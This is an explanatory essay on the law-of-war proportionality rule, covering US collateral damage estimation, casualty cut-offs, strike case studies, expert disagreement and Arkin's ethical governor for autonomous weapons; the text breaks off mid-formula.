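# The proportionality rule, autonomous weapons and AI cyber agents

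## What the proportionality rule asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs what armed forces may do once fighting has begun. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm (deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects) would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The expected death of a shopkeeper across the street, for example, does not by itself make it unlawful to bomb a barracks. Commanders apply the rule daily, mostly out of public view. In the last decade or so, it has also become a standard objection to autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, because many critics doubt that a machine could make the comparison. AI software that carries out cyber operations raises the same doubt. The strength of the objection depends on what the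 comparison involves when a human makes it.

### The text

States first wrote the proportionality rule into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. In the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), Article 51(5)(b) covers an attack that "may be expected" to kill or injure civilians incidentally, or to damage civilian objects, if the total harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching one that fits this description. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it comes to fit the description.

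A treaty binds only the states that join it, and some states, including the United States and Israel, have not joined the Protocol. The rule still binds them as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding. *Proportionality in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of a large ICRC study of customary law, states the rule in nearly the same words as the Protocol and finds that it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a research paper for the London institute Chatham House, reports general agreement that the rule is customary. Lawyers disagree about how broad it is, and some think the customary version also protects people other than civilians, such as wounded soldiers.

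A war crime conviction requires more than a breach of the proportionality rule. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person commits a war crime by intentionally launching an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. For instance, a commander who expects harm that is excessive but not clearly so breaks the rule without committing this crime. About twenty military, academic and government experts discussed the rule in Quebec in 2016, and Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records their agreement that "clearly" belongs only to the criminal law, not to the rule that binds armies.

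### Three steps and one lorry

Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, splits the comparison into three tasks. The first is to estimate the civilian harm by predicting what a particular weapon will do to civilians at a particular place and time. The second is to assess the military advantage, and the third is to judge whether the harm is excessive given that advantage. In his view, different people can do these tasks, and a commander who relies on an analyst's estimate of the harm can still reach a valid judgement.

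In a hypothetical case, a lorry full of artillery shells is parked on a quiet front at two in the morning, beside an apartment block where sixty people are asleep. The attacker's staff estimate that bombing the lorry would set off the shells, bring down one stairwell and kill about twenty of the residents. It would also leave one enemy battery short of ammunition for a day, but neither side plans to move. Killing twenty people for that advantage looks plainly excessive. Gisel cites a Belgian military manual that gives a very similar example, in which an attacker may not bomb an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city.

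If the attack takes place at eleven in the morning instead, most of the residents are at work and the estimate drops to two deaths. The lorry's military value is the same, but it is now at least arguable that the attack is proportionate.

If the enemy were instead going to open an offensive at dawn with these shells, the staff would still expect twenty deaths from a strike at two in the morning, but the military advantage might now include blunting the first hours of the assault. A commander who had refused the strike would have to reconsider, and two honest officers could differ on whether the decision should change. Zając similarly notes that one tank matters little until it blocks the road a commander has chosen for a major offensive, and that it would matter little again if he chose another road. The Quebec experts accepted that military advantage depends on the circumstances. Several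 of them said that "a life is a life", whoever the civilian is and whatever the war. Yet the number of civilian deaths an attacker may lawfully cause in destroying the same kind of tank can vary from one conflict to another, because the advantage varies.

The answer also depends on how likely the attack is to gain the advantage and on which weapons the attacker can use. If the lorry may well have driven off before the bomb arrives, the advantage counts for less, because Gillard treats the likelihood of an advantage as part of its weight. If the attacker can use a smaller weapon, the attack does less harm. Israel's High Court gave the example in 2006 of a sniper firing from his porch. It said soldiers may shoot back even if they risk hitting a civilian, but may not bomb the building from the air if that would kill or injure scores of residents and passers-by.

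The enemy may have parked the lorry there on purpose, to use the residents as a shield. The Protocol forbids this, but the attacker must still meet its own duties when the other side breaks the rules. Gillard counts the deaths of involuntary human shields in full when assessing proportionality.

Deciding what counts as "the attack" leaves some room for manipulation. Suppose the air force means to hit thirty such lorries tonight, and only the loss of all thirty would stop the offensive. Gillard would then have the commander weigh the thirty strikes as one attack, provided that the expected deaths at all thirty sites are counted along with the advantage. But the ICRC insists in *The Principle of Proportionality* (2023), a fact sheet on cyber operations, that an attack considered as a whole is still a finite operation and must not be confused with the entire war effort. The words "concrete and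 direct" also limit what a commander may count, because they exclude speculative gains. The advantage must also be military, so damage to the enemy population's morale does not count.

### Judging before the event

Proportionality under the treaty depends on the harm that may be expected and the advantage that is anticipated before the attack. If the staff expected two deaths on good evidence and the bomb killed thirty people, the thirty deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. An attacker who expected a massacre for a trivial gain broke the rule even if everybody in the block happened to be out.

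The attacker's expectations must be reasonable. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who never asked whether anyone lived in the targeted block therefore cannot plead ignorance. Lawyers usually call this person the reasonable commander, a phrase proposed in 2000 by a committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee expected many officers to agree in clear cases, but conceded that those with different training, combat experience and national histories might disagree in close ones. The ICRC describes the reasonable commander as someone with military training and experience who uses, in good faith, information from every source reasonably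 available. For a cyber operation, those sources should include technical experts.

The experts in Quebec disagreed about the standard. One thought it inherently subjective, and another replied that the law cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation. A third wanted to drop the term "military commander" because it came from criminal law. Several others wanted to keep it because the person who decides on an attack is a soldier with military training.

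The judgement continues after the aircraft takes off. If the pilot arrives over the apartment block and sees that the residents have come down into the street, the estimate of two deaths no longer holds and the attacker has to make the comparison again. Gisel records that the duty applies to everyone from the officer who approves a planned strike down to whoever pulls the trigger. He also records that this is difficult in practice, because pilots today often do not see the target and their bombs fly to coordinates entered beforehand.

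### Why the law sets no exchange rate

The Protocol does not specify how many lives a lorry is worth. The committee on the NATO bombing gave the usual reason, which is that the comparison is between unlike quantities and values. Another likely reason is that even if states could agree on a number of lives for a lorry-load of shells, the number would be wrong as soon as somebody's plans changed, and in war plans change by the hour. States wanted a rule that would fit every kind of attack, so they accepted a less precise one. According to one of the Quebec experts, the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested "excessive" when delegates were looking for a word other than "proportionate", and they kept it without much discussion.

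A ratio is hard to set even when there are lives on both sides. For attacks that save the attacker's own soldiers, the philosopher Thomas Hurka has proposed weighing enemy civilians against soldiers at roughly one to one. Zając, who discusses the proposal, notes that such a clear trade is rare in war, and Hurka would not condemn an act that kills 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers. In Quebec, one expert raised the case of an attack that foils an enemy massacre of civilians, which puts civilian lives on both sides, but the meeting produced no ratio for that case either.

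Military manuals help only at the extremes. An attacker may strike an ammunition dump although a farmer is ploughing the next field; an attacker may not bomb a refugee camp because the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers. Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard, which seems fair, although nearly all the hard decisions fall inside the width. (How far experienced officers agree there is an empirical question, and so is the reliability of the estimates that their staffs give them.)

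According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, the interests of the civilian population should prevail when a commander doubts whether an attack is proportionate. Zając reads current law as more permissive, allowing the attack to go ahead. He contrasts this with the legal scholar Adil Haque's ethical view that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A human officer can go through a career without settling how to handle such doubt, but a programmer who wanted a weapon to make the judgement would have to choose a default.

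### The neighbouring rules

An attack can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful. The ICRC's online casebook lists a lawful target, incidental harm that is not excessive, and feasible precautions as separate requirements. The first requirement comes from the principle of distinction, which confines attacks to combatants and to military objectives, which are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. If the lorry is carrying bread to the residents, the attacker may not target it, however little harm the attack would cause.

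The attacker must also take precautions. It must do everything feasible to verify what the lorry is carrying, and choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If the lorry will certainly still be there at eleven, when the block is nearly empty, and waiting loses the attacker nothing, the attacker must wait, even if the deaths expected at two in the morning would not be excessive.

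"Proportionality" also has other meanings in international law. A state that uses force in self-defence must keep that force proportionate to the armed attack and to the aim of stopping it. When a state responds to another state's breach with countermeasures (non-forcible steps that would otherwise be unlawful), they must be commensurate with the injury it has suffered.

### Which steps a machine would take over

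A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human decides whether to attack. It can take over estimating civilian harm, at least the harm from blast and falling masonry. Zając describes that part of the estimate as physics rather than ethics and points out that staffs already use software for it. A system that ranks targets by importance also, in effect, makes a first assessment of the military advantage. The human still judges whether the civilian harm would be excessive, provided that the human actually makes that judgement.

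An autonomous weapon, once a human has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The human who launches it may know that it will look for ammunition lorries, but not which lorry it will find or what will be next to it. So the weapon has to estimate the civilian harm itself, unless its user sends it only where there are no civilians. The weapon could also assess the military advantage and judge whether the harm would be excessive, or a commander could do both beforehand, in general terms, for every lorry in a given sector that night. Zając argues that people can sometimes do this hours or even days ahead without any loss. For that to be true, the advantage of destroying a lorry must not change in the meantime, as it could if someone brought forward an offensive or called one off.

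With a human in the loop, the system does not attack until a person approves that specific attack, so the person can still judge each case on its own facts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Meeting the duty to cancel a strike that has become excessive then depends on whether that person notices in time.

An AI cyber agent is software that uses a machine-learning model to choose and carry out the steps of a cyber operation without human approval of each one. Self-spreading malware also acts without such approval, but it follows fixed instructions. Suppose an army tells an agent to disable the database that dispatches the lorry instead of bombing the lorry itself. The agent chooses its route while it is running, and may go through a telephone company or a hospital's server. The ICRC counts harm to the systems an operation passes through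 as well as harm to its target, so each new route requires a new estimate of civilian harm and a new judgement of whether that harm is excessive. If the agent targets another system because it cannot reach the database, the military advantage changes too. The agent would have to carry out all three steps itself for any choice its operators did not foresee. The proportionality rule applies only if the operation is an "attack" in the legal sense, and which cyber operations qualify is disputed.

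## How military staffs estimate civilian harm, and how far experts agree on what is excessive

Estimating civilian harm is the easiest of the comparison's three steps to turn into a procedure. American staffs use a method called collateral damage estimation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out in detail. The Joint Chiefs issued the instruction's first version, CJCSI 3160.01, in 2009. The Pentagon keeps a later edition secret, so outsiders have to judge the method mainly by the 2015 text.

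### Five questions and five levels

The method for estimating civilian harm starts from five questions. First, has someone positively identified the target? Second, are there civilians or civilian objects within range of the weapon's effects? Third, could a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, spare them and still achieve the aim? Fourth, if not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Fifth, would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

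Analysts work through up to five levels and stop at the first one that gives a "low" estimate. At Level 1, the analyst continues only if someone has identified the target. The analyst checks that the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use force) allow the attack, then draws a hazard area around the target on an image that is normally no more than 90 days old. The radius at this level covers nearly every conventional weapon in the American inventory. The estimate is low if no civilian object lies inside the area and the target neither serves civilians nor threatens to release something toxic. Otherwise it is high, and the analyst goes on to the next level.

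Levels 2 to 4 shrink the radius by limiting the attacker to particular weapons. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon, and Level 3 a specific warhead and fuze. Through Level 3, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, so a low estimate does not mean no risk. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and that the bomb explodes below ground or inside the target building, where earth or walls absorb the fragments. The main danger is then that a neighbouring building collapses, so the radius depends on how well nearby buildings resist blast.

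Much of this work is mitigation, which means changing the attack so that it harms fewer civilians. A bomb throws most of its fragments forward, so the pilot can approach from a direction that sends them away from houses. Staff can also change the fuze or move the aim point. However, a bomb aimed off-centre may leave the target standing, and air defences may make the approach that is safest for civilians too dangerous for the aircraft.

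If civilians are still inside the hazard area, the analyst estimates casualties at Level 5. For each affected building or outdoor space, the analyst multiplies the affected floor area by the number of people per 1,000 square feet and by a casualty factor. A regional table gives the density for each kind of place, such as apartments, schools and hospitals, during the day, at night and during special events. The casualty factor is 1.0 for people who are outdoors or close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer part of the hazard area reaches. A dual-use object, such as a power station that supplies both a city and an army, always needs a Level 5 estimate. The analyst counts everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty unless intelligence shows otherwise.

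### A worked estimate

Suppose the ammunition lorry is parked in an open-air market, and the bomb endangers people within 50 metres. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A circle with that radius covers π × 50², or about 7,850 square metres. By day there is one person per 100 square metres, so about 79 people are inside the circle. If each has a 30% chance of being killed, the expected number of deaths is:

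7,850 × 0.01 × 0.30 ≈ 24

At night the market has a tenth as many people, and the same calculation gives about 2 deaths.

The American worksheet would give higher figures for the same market because it counts casualties, which include the injured, and assigns everyone outdoors a casualty factor of 1.0. It would estimate 79 casualties by day and 8 at night. Two analysts could therefore give a commander figures of 79 and 24 for the same attack.

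Errors in the inputs carry through to the result. If the market is twice as busy as listed in the table, the expected deaths double. An error in the radius matters even more, because the area grows with the square of the radius. With a radius of 60 metres instead of 50, the daytime figure rises from 24 to 34. Even with perfect inputs, 24 would only be an average, and the bomb could kill nobody or fifty people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present a Level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count.

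The calculation also leaves out the lorry's military value, so it cannot show whether 24 deaths would be excessive. The estimate is the same whether the shells are for an offensive at dawn or for a battery that has stopped firing. When the instruction explains what a Level 5 estimate answers, it repeats only the part of the fifth question about whether a higher commander must decide. The commander still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage.

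### The casualty cut-off

The casualty cut-off determined who had to make that decision. Under the 2015 instruction, each operation's rules of engagement set the cut-off as a number of expected civilian casualties. If the estimate exceeded that number, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. With a cut-off of 10, the estimate for the market strike would exceed the limit by day but not at night, so the analyst would classify the estimate as low and add the restriction "Night attack only".

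A strike below the cut-off can still be unlawful. Eight casualties may be excessive if the lorry is nearly worthless, and a strike far above the cut-off may be proportionate if the target is important enough. (The same distinction matters for the limits that journalists later reported in Gaza.)

The trade publication Defense Daily traces the cut-off to a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the drone operations cell that night, recalls that a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. A few months later, by his account, US Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance, partly so that commanders could settle such arguments with lawyers. Gersten is not neutral about the lawyers, but his account explains why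 officers might have wanted a number.

The resulting cut-off was 30 civilian casualties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Defense Daily. Later cut-offs varied with the target. Gersten says the figure would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. For most targets it was zero during much of the Obama administration, until the rules were loosened at the end of 2016. Gersten also describes waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a cut-off of 15, and says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If so, the cut-off made officers stop and ask, but it did not prevent any strikes in those cases.

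The Pentagon dropped civilian casualty cut-offs in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought this was a mistake, because having a number at least made officers discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said that lower cut-offs led to less harm. Retired general David Deptula argued that a cut-off of zero went well beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Defense Daily gives no figures for Woods's claim or Deptula's, and both would be hard to test without knowing how accurate the underlying estimates were.

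### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. It also leaves out secondary explosions, because analysts cannot consistently predict them. The shells in the ammunition lorry beside the apartment block would do most of the damage, so the staff's estimate of twenty deaths would have to come from some other analysis.

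Many attacks get a rougher estimate or none. The instruction does not require this procedure for tank guns or for most cannon and rockets fired directly from aircraft, although the law of proportionality still applies to them. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually spoken. The instruction calls this a degraded form of the method and says it can increase the risk.

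The estimate also leaves out most reverberating effects, meaning indirect but foreseeable harm such as deaths in a hospital that loses power. Specialist agencies do estimate casualties from toxic plumes and from floods after damage to a dam. But if an analyst cannot keep a bomb's effects away from a civilian power line and nothing else is at risk, the analyst records a low Level 5 estimate. The worksheet has no entry for patients who would die because the power failed.

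Small omissions of this kind can add up over a campaign. A RAND review of the battle for Raqqa, a Syrian city that Islamic State held, found that coalition forces closely considered the casualty risk of each strike but largely ignored the long-term effect on civilian livelihoods. According to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022), which reports the review, about 60 to 80% of the city became uninhabitable. A staff could have made a defensible estimate for each strike without foreseeing damage on that scale.

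In 2015 the US military had no joint method for estimating civilian harm from cyber operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to develop one with US Cyber Command, using the same five questions. They pointed out that a thousand miles of physical distance may matter less than the number of links between two systems, or the similarity of their code. An analyst therefore has to know which other systems are connected to a server or run similar software, and who depends on them, rather than just count the people near it. Shared military and civilian networks add a risk of cascading effects, and the instruction calls for extensive intelligence to identify these effects.

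### How the estimates compare with later counts

Comparing each estimate with the number of people the strike killed would help check the method. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon in 2003 and later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that he had not seen the Pentagon do this in more than twenty years. He said American forces stopped making ground investigations in Afghanistan in 2015, so nobody checked the anticipated deaths against the actual ones. He also said his team used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, which biased the models from the start.

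The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates the method with data on weapons and strikes. It said statistics on how well a particular tool reduces casualties were generally impractical, because many other things affect the outcome. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said the statistics were practical and necessary, given the differences he had seen between predicted and actual harm.

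Current records would make such a comparison difficult. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that keep their data in separate spreadsheets, and officials who could not open a damage assessment they needed because it was on a classified network. One American officer said he knew data were missing but could not say how much. Even total death counts are uncertain. The coalition's figure for Raqqa was 178 civilians killed, but other estimates were much higher.

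A strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017 shows how large the error can be. An American aircraft dropped a bomb of about 500 pounds on a building to kill two snipers on the second floor. According to the military investigation that Defense Daily describes, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were in the building, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and accounts conflict on whether anyone had warned of a high risk to civilians. The estimate failed because the staff did not know about the civilians and because the method does not cover secondary explosions.

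A better estimate of civilian harm would not have prevented the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, because analysts had misidentified the target. Defense Daily (2021) reports that six drones followed a white Toyota for eight hours while analysts worried that the containers in it held explosives. The containers were for water, and the driver was an aid worker. The strike killed ten civilians, including the driver and seven children. Lewis said the case fitted a pattern of misidentified targets and civilians who had wandered into the area. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentification. In an earlier study of drone strikes, Lewis found cases in which someone on the team knew that civilians were present but the information never reached the commander. Software that passed on every such report might have saved some of those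 civilians without having to assess proportionality.

These cases do not show how often the estimates are wrong, because investigators look at disasters and have less reason to examine a strike in which the staff expected ten deaths and nobody died. Garlasco thought the estimates were probably too high in some situations and too low in others. Correcting them would help attackers as well as civilians, since commanders may be rejecting some lawful strikes because the estimates are too high. It would also help anyone training software to make the estimates, since the software would need reliable records of what earlier strikes did.

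### How far experts agree on "excessive"

Two commanders with the same accurate estimate could still disagree about whether the expected harm was excessive. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how much experts disagree by giving participants dilemmas about how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of striking a legitimate military target. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works, the participants included 234 military officers and 289 academic experts in law or in the philosophy of morality and war, the academics coming from 11 countries. The officers came from two countries. The researchers also surveyed laypeople.

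*Unreliable Protection* reports a study that used three tests of reliability: whether experts gave similar answers, whether their answers responded to factors that ought to matter, and whether they resisted bias. Academics and officers did well on the second test, and laypeople did not. But neither group of experts reached a reasonable level of agreement.

These two results are compatible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one officer would accept 2 civilian deaths to destroy the lorry on a quiet front and 10 on the eve of an offensive, while another would accept 15 and 60. Both officers understand that the advantage has grown and adjust their answers in the right direction, but in both situations they would disagree about a strike likely to kill 12 civilians.

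It is less clear how far this applies to real decisions. A person answering a survey has no staff, legal adviser or superior to consult, and nobody dies if the answer is wrong. Discussion might bring officers closer together, while time pressure might push them further apart. Two countries are also a small sample of the world's armed forces, and officers who trained together under the same rules of engagement might agree more. Officers who disagree about where harm becomes excessive could still agree almost unanimously about extreme cases.

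A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the finding casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance about proportionality. This may be too strong, since guidance that rules out only the extremes is still useful. The article suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting rather than from rules or consequences. That might improve officers' training, but it would not tell civilians how many deaths an officer was willing to accept.

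### What the disagreement means for machines

The experiment weakens an assumption that critics of autonomous weapons often make, that a human commander is a reliable standard a machine would fail to meet. If competent officers disagree widely about the same attack, the protection civilians get depends partly on which officer is in command, and it would be unfair to fault a machine just for departing from one officer's answer.

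Defenders of human judgement can fairly reply that the reasonable commander standard never required officers to agree in close cases. But the wider the range of answers that count as reasonable, the less the standard protects civilians, whether a human or a machine applies it.

Disagreement among experts also makes the machine harder to build, because developers often train software on many examples paired with correct answers, and here experts do not agree on the answers. If one officer would accept 2 deaths and another 15, a developer could train the system on the average, but neither officer might defend a figure of 8 or 9. The developer could instead follow one officer, or one army's legal office, but would then be making policy about how many civilians the weapon may kill. Testing is difficult for the same reason, since a system that accepted 8 deaths would pass only if the second officer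 judged it.

Past investigations are not an easy substitute, because an investigator usually knows how many people died and the verdict should not depend on that number. Broude and Levy (2019) designed an experiment on this problem with laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience (*Outcome Bias and Expertise*). If knowing the outcome does sway investigators, a system trained on their verdicts would learn the bias too.

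A developer could still check that a system accepts fewer deaths when the military advantage shrinks, and that its answer stays the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. These are versions of the second and third tests in the experiment, and a machine might do better on them than a tired officer. But a system could pass both and still accept ten times too many deaths in every case. If an army installed that program in thousands of weapons, they would all repeat the same mistake, whereas officers' thresholds vary. Anyone who tries to automate the weighing, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed with his "ethical governor", therefore has to decide whose threshold the program will use.

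## Arkin's ethical governor and language models as judges of civilian harm

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, spent three years with US Army funding trying to build the law of war into the software of an armed robot. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the result as an artificial "conscience". His first full design, in 2007, ran to 117 pages, and *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Arkin's description of its steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He published a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in 2009. Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype in simulation, and he did not claim that an army could use it. The design is still useful because it is specific enough to show who makes each part of the proportionality judgement.

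### How the governor works

Arkin's ethical governor is the part of his design that sits between the software that controls the robot and the parts that aim and fire. He borrowed the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Whenever the control software proposes lethal force, the governor checks the proposal and either blocks it or lets it through, sometimes with a different weapon or firing position. If it blocks the attack, it reports which rule the attack would have broken.

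Some of these rules forbid the robot from attacking, such as by striking a hospital or firing outside the mission area. Other rules, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, require it to attack, and these come only from the mission's rules of engagement. Each rule is a logical statement about facts that the software can mark as true or false. For example, the rule protecting cultural sites blocks an attack if the robot has identified a target and that target is near a cultural landmark.

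Before the governor considers any target, a human must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then uses the robot's sensor data to check how certain the identification of the target is. If the certainty falls below a threshold set for the mission, the robot holds its fire, though it may move to get a better look. Next the governor checks the prohibitions and stops the attack if any of them applies. Finally, at least one obligation must apply. The default is not to shoot, so the robot leaves alone a target that it is permitted but not ordered to attack.

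A separate module deals with civilian harm only after these checks. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would work. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, predicts casualties and building damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. Then it compares that total with the harm that the target's "military necessity" allows. (Arkin uses the phrase for the target's importance, which is close to what the treaty calls military advantage.) If the harm is too high, the module repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

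For the simulation, Arkin's team made up a table of how much civilian harm each level of necessity would allow:

| Military necessity of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

In one test, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The attack had a necessity value of 2. The governor rejected release positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments, but allowed the attack from a position that spared both and might kill the people in the taxi.

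### Where the judgement comes in

The governor permitted the strike near the taxi because somebody had already classed a few deaths in a taxi as "low" harm and decided that low harm was acceptable for a target of necessity 2. The module predicts the deaths, but people determine what counts as excessive when they choose the necessity rating, set the boundaries between low, medium and high harm, and fill in the table.

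The example of the ammunition lorry beside the apartment block shows how much depends on these ratings. Assume that twenty expected deaths count as high harm. On the quiet front, the officer planning the mission rates the lorry 2, and the governor blocks the strike. On the eve of the offensive, the officer rates it 5, and the governor permits the strike. The software runs the same calculation both times, and the rating is its only information about the offensive.

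The ratings are also inexact. Arkin's team describes the necessity of the targets in the convoy test as relatively low in one place and moderate in another. The table sets no upper limit on the high harm it permits for a target rated 5, so such a target would justify two hundred deaths as readily as twenty. The predicted total also includes casualties among soldiers and damage to buildings, so somebody has to decide how a dead civilian compares with a dead soldier or a ruined house before the module can add them up.

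A smaller problem concerns the duty to take precautions. The search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes. In the simulation's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and endangered them within 20 feet. Preferring the bomb may be defensible in that case, since the missile would probably fail. But where a smaller weapon would do nearly as well, the procedure could settle on the bomb without testing the alternative. A programmer could fix this fairly easily, unlike the problem with the table.

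Despite these limits, a robot that refused an angry commander's order to fire at a hospital would be a real gain, as would a record of why it refused. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a companion program that tells the operator why the robot will not attack. Overriding the refusal requires approval from two people and sends a message to military lawyers, which Arkin hopes would discourage illegal attacks. The governor applies a proportionality judgement that people have made in advance, and it may do so more faithfully than they would.

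### The objection that no metric exists

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, rejects proposals to make such weapons obey the law through algorithms or through software that imitates human thought. It argues that the law can require subjective decisions and that the weapons would lack the human qualities needed to make them. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, another critic, objects that no metric exists for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

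Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, explains why Arkin's table does not answer Sharkey's objection, even though it is a metric of sorts. He argues that "excessive" has meaning only in the circumstances of a particular attack. Commanders reach different conclusions from one another, and a human rights lawyer would reach different ones again, so there is no single set of assessments to program. An autonomous weapon also moves the decision from the soldier at the scene to whoever writes the software. Wagner concludes that these weapons would be lawful so rarely that they would be useless.

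That conclusion seems too strong for a weapon sent where there are no civilians, because there is nothing to weigh. The rest of his argument is harder to answer. If one officer's table allows medium harm at level 3 and another's allows only low harm, no measurement would show which is right. But human commanders have no metric either, so Human Rights Watch must also claim that people can weigh such things well without one. The survey of officers and academics makes that claim harder to defend.

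### Arkin's reply

Arkin replies in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that a machine needs only to obey the law better than human soldiers do, without becoming worse at its mission, and does not need the full moral abilities of a human. He thinks this standard is attainable in narrow, well-understood situations, "but not soon and not easily".

Arkin's case rests mostly on human failings. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure whom it is looking at. It can combine information from many sensors quickly, and it feels no fear or wish for revenge. It also need not suffer from what Arkin calls scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He says that if robots did kill fewer civilians than soldiers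 do, there might even be a moral duty to use them, and notes that Human Rights Watch has made a similar argument for precision-guided bombs in cities.

These are good reasons to think that a machine might someday make fewer mistaken identifications and commit fewer atrocities, but they have less to do with proportionality. A robot that can wait until it is sure the lorry is carrying shells still has to judge how many residents' deaths would be justified by destroying them.

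Arkin's condition that the robot must not become worse at its mission allows some comparisons without putting a value on the target. Suppose that in one campaign human crews destroy 80 lorries and kill 60 civilians, and that robots in the same conditions would destroy 80 and kill 40. The robots have done better, whatever a lorry is worth. If they destroy only 70 lorries and kill 40 civilians, the verdict depends on whether ten lorries are worth twenty lives, and Sharkey's objection applies again. A campaign with a good total can also include individual attacks that nobody could justify. A robot force might kill fewer people overall and still flatten an apartment block to destroy one lorry, which the law forbids whatever the total.

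Many people would want more from a robot than a better record than soldiers have. In an online survey that Arkin ran as part of the Army project, 66% of respondents thought that a robot should meet higher ethical standards than a soldier, although respondents from the military and from policy jobs were more inclined to hold both to the same standard. (The typical respondent was a well-educated Western man in his twenties or thirties, so the figure is no guide to public opinion at large.)

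The two sides are closer on policy than the argument suggests. Arkin supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards and says he is not averse to a ban, but he thinks a ban would be premature and hard to enforce. Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, similarly argues in his reply to Human Rights Watch that a ban based on speculation about future weapons would rule out any that might spare civilians. Both arguments address what to do while the engineering is unfinished, and neither provides a way to fill in Arkin's table.

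### Can utilitarianism supply the values?

*Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (Winter, 2018) proposes basing the weighing of military gain against civilian harm on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Winter sees the proportionality rule as a military form of the same idea, with gain in place of pleasure and harm in place of pain. Engineers could therefore start from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century methods for comparing pleasures and pains. Policy makers, officers and programmers would then turn those methods into algorithms.

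Bentham wanted to measure a pleasure or a pain by features such as how long it lasts, how certain it is and how many people it affects. Some of this fits the lorry well. Say that destroying it has an 80% chance of leaving the enemy battery short of shells for 24 hours, and that twenty residents would die. Write H for the value of an hour's shortage and L for the value of a resident's life. The gain then outweighs the harm if:

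0.8 × 24 × H > 20 × L

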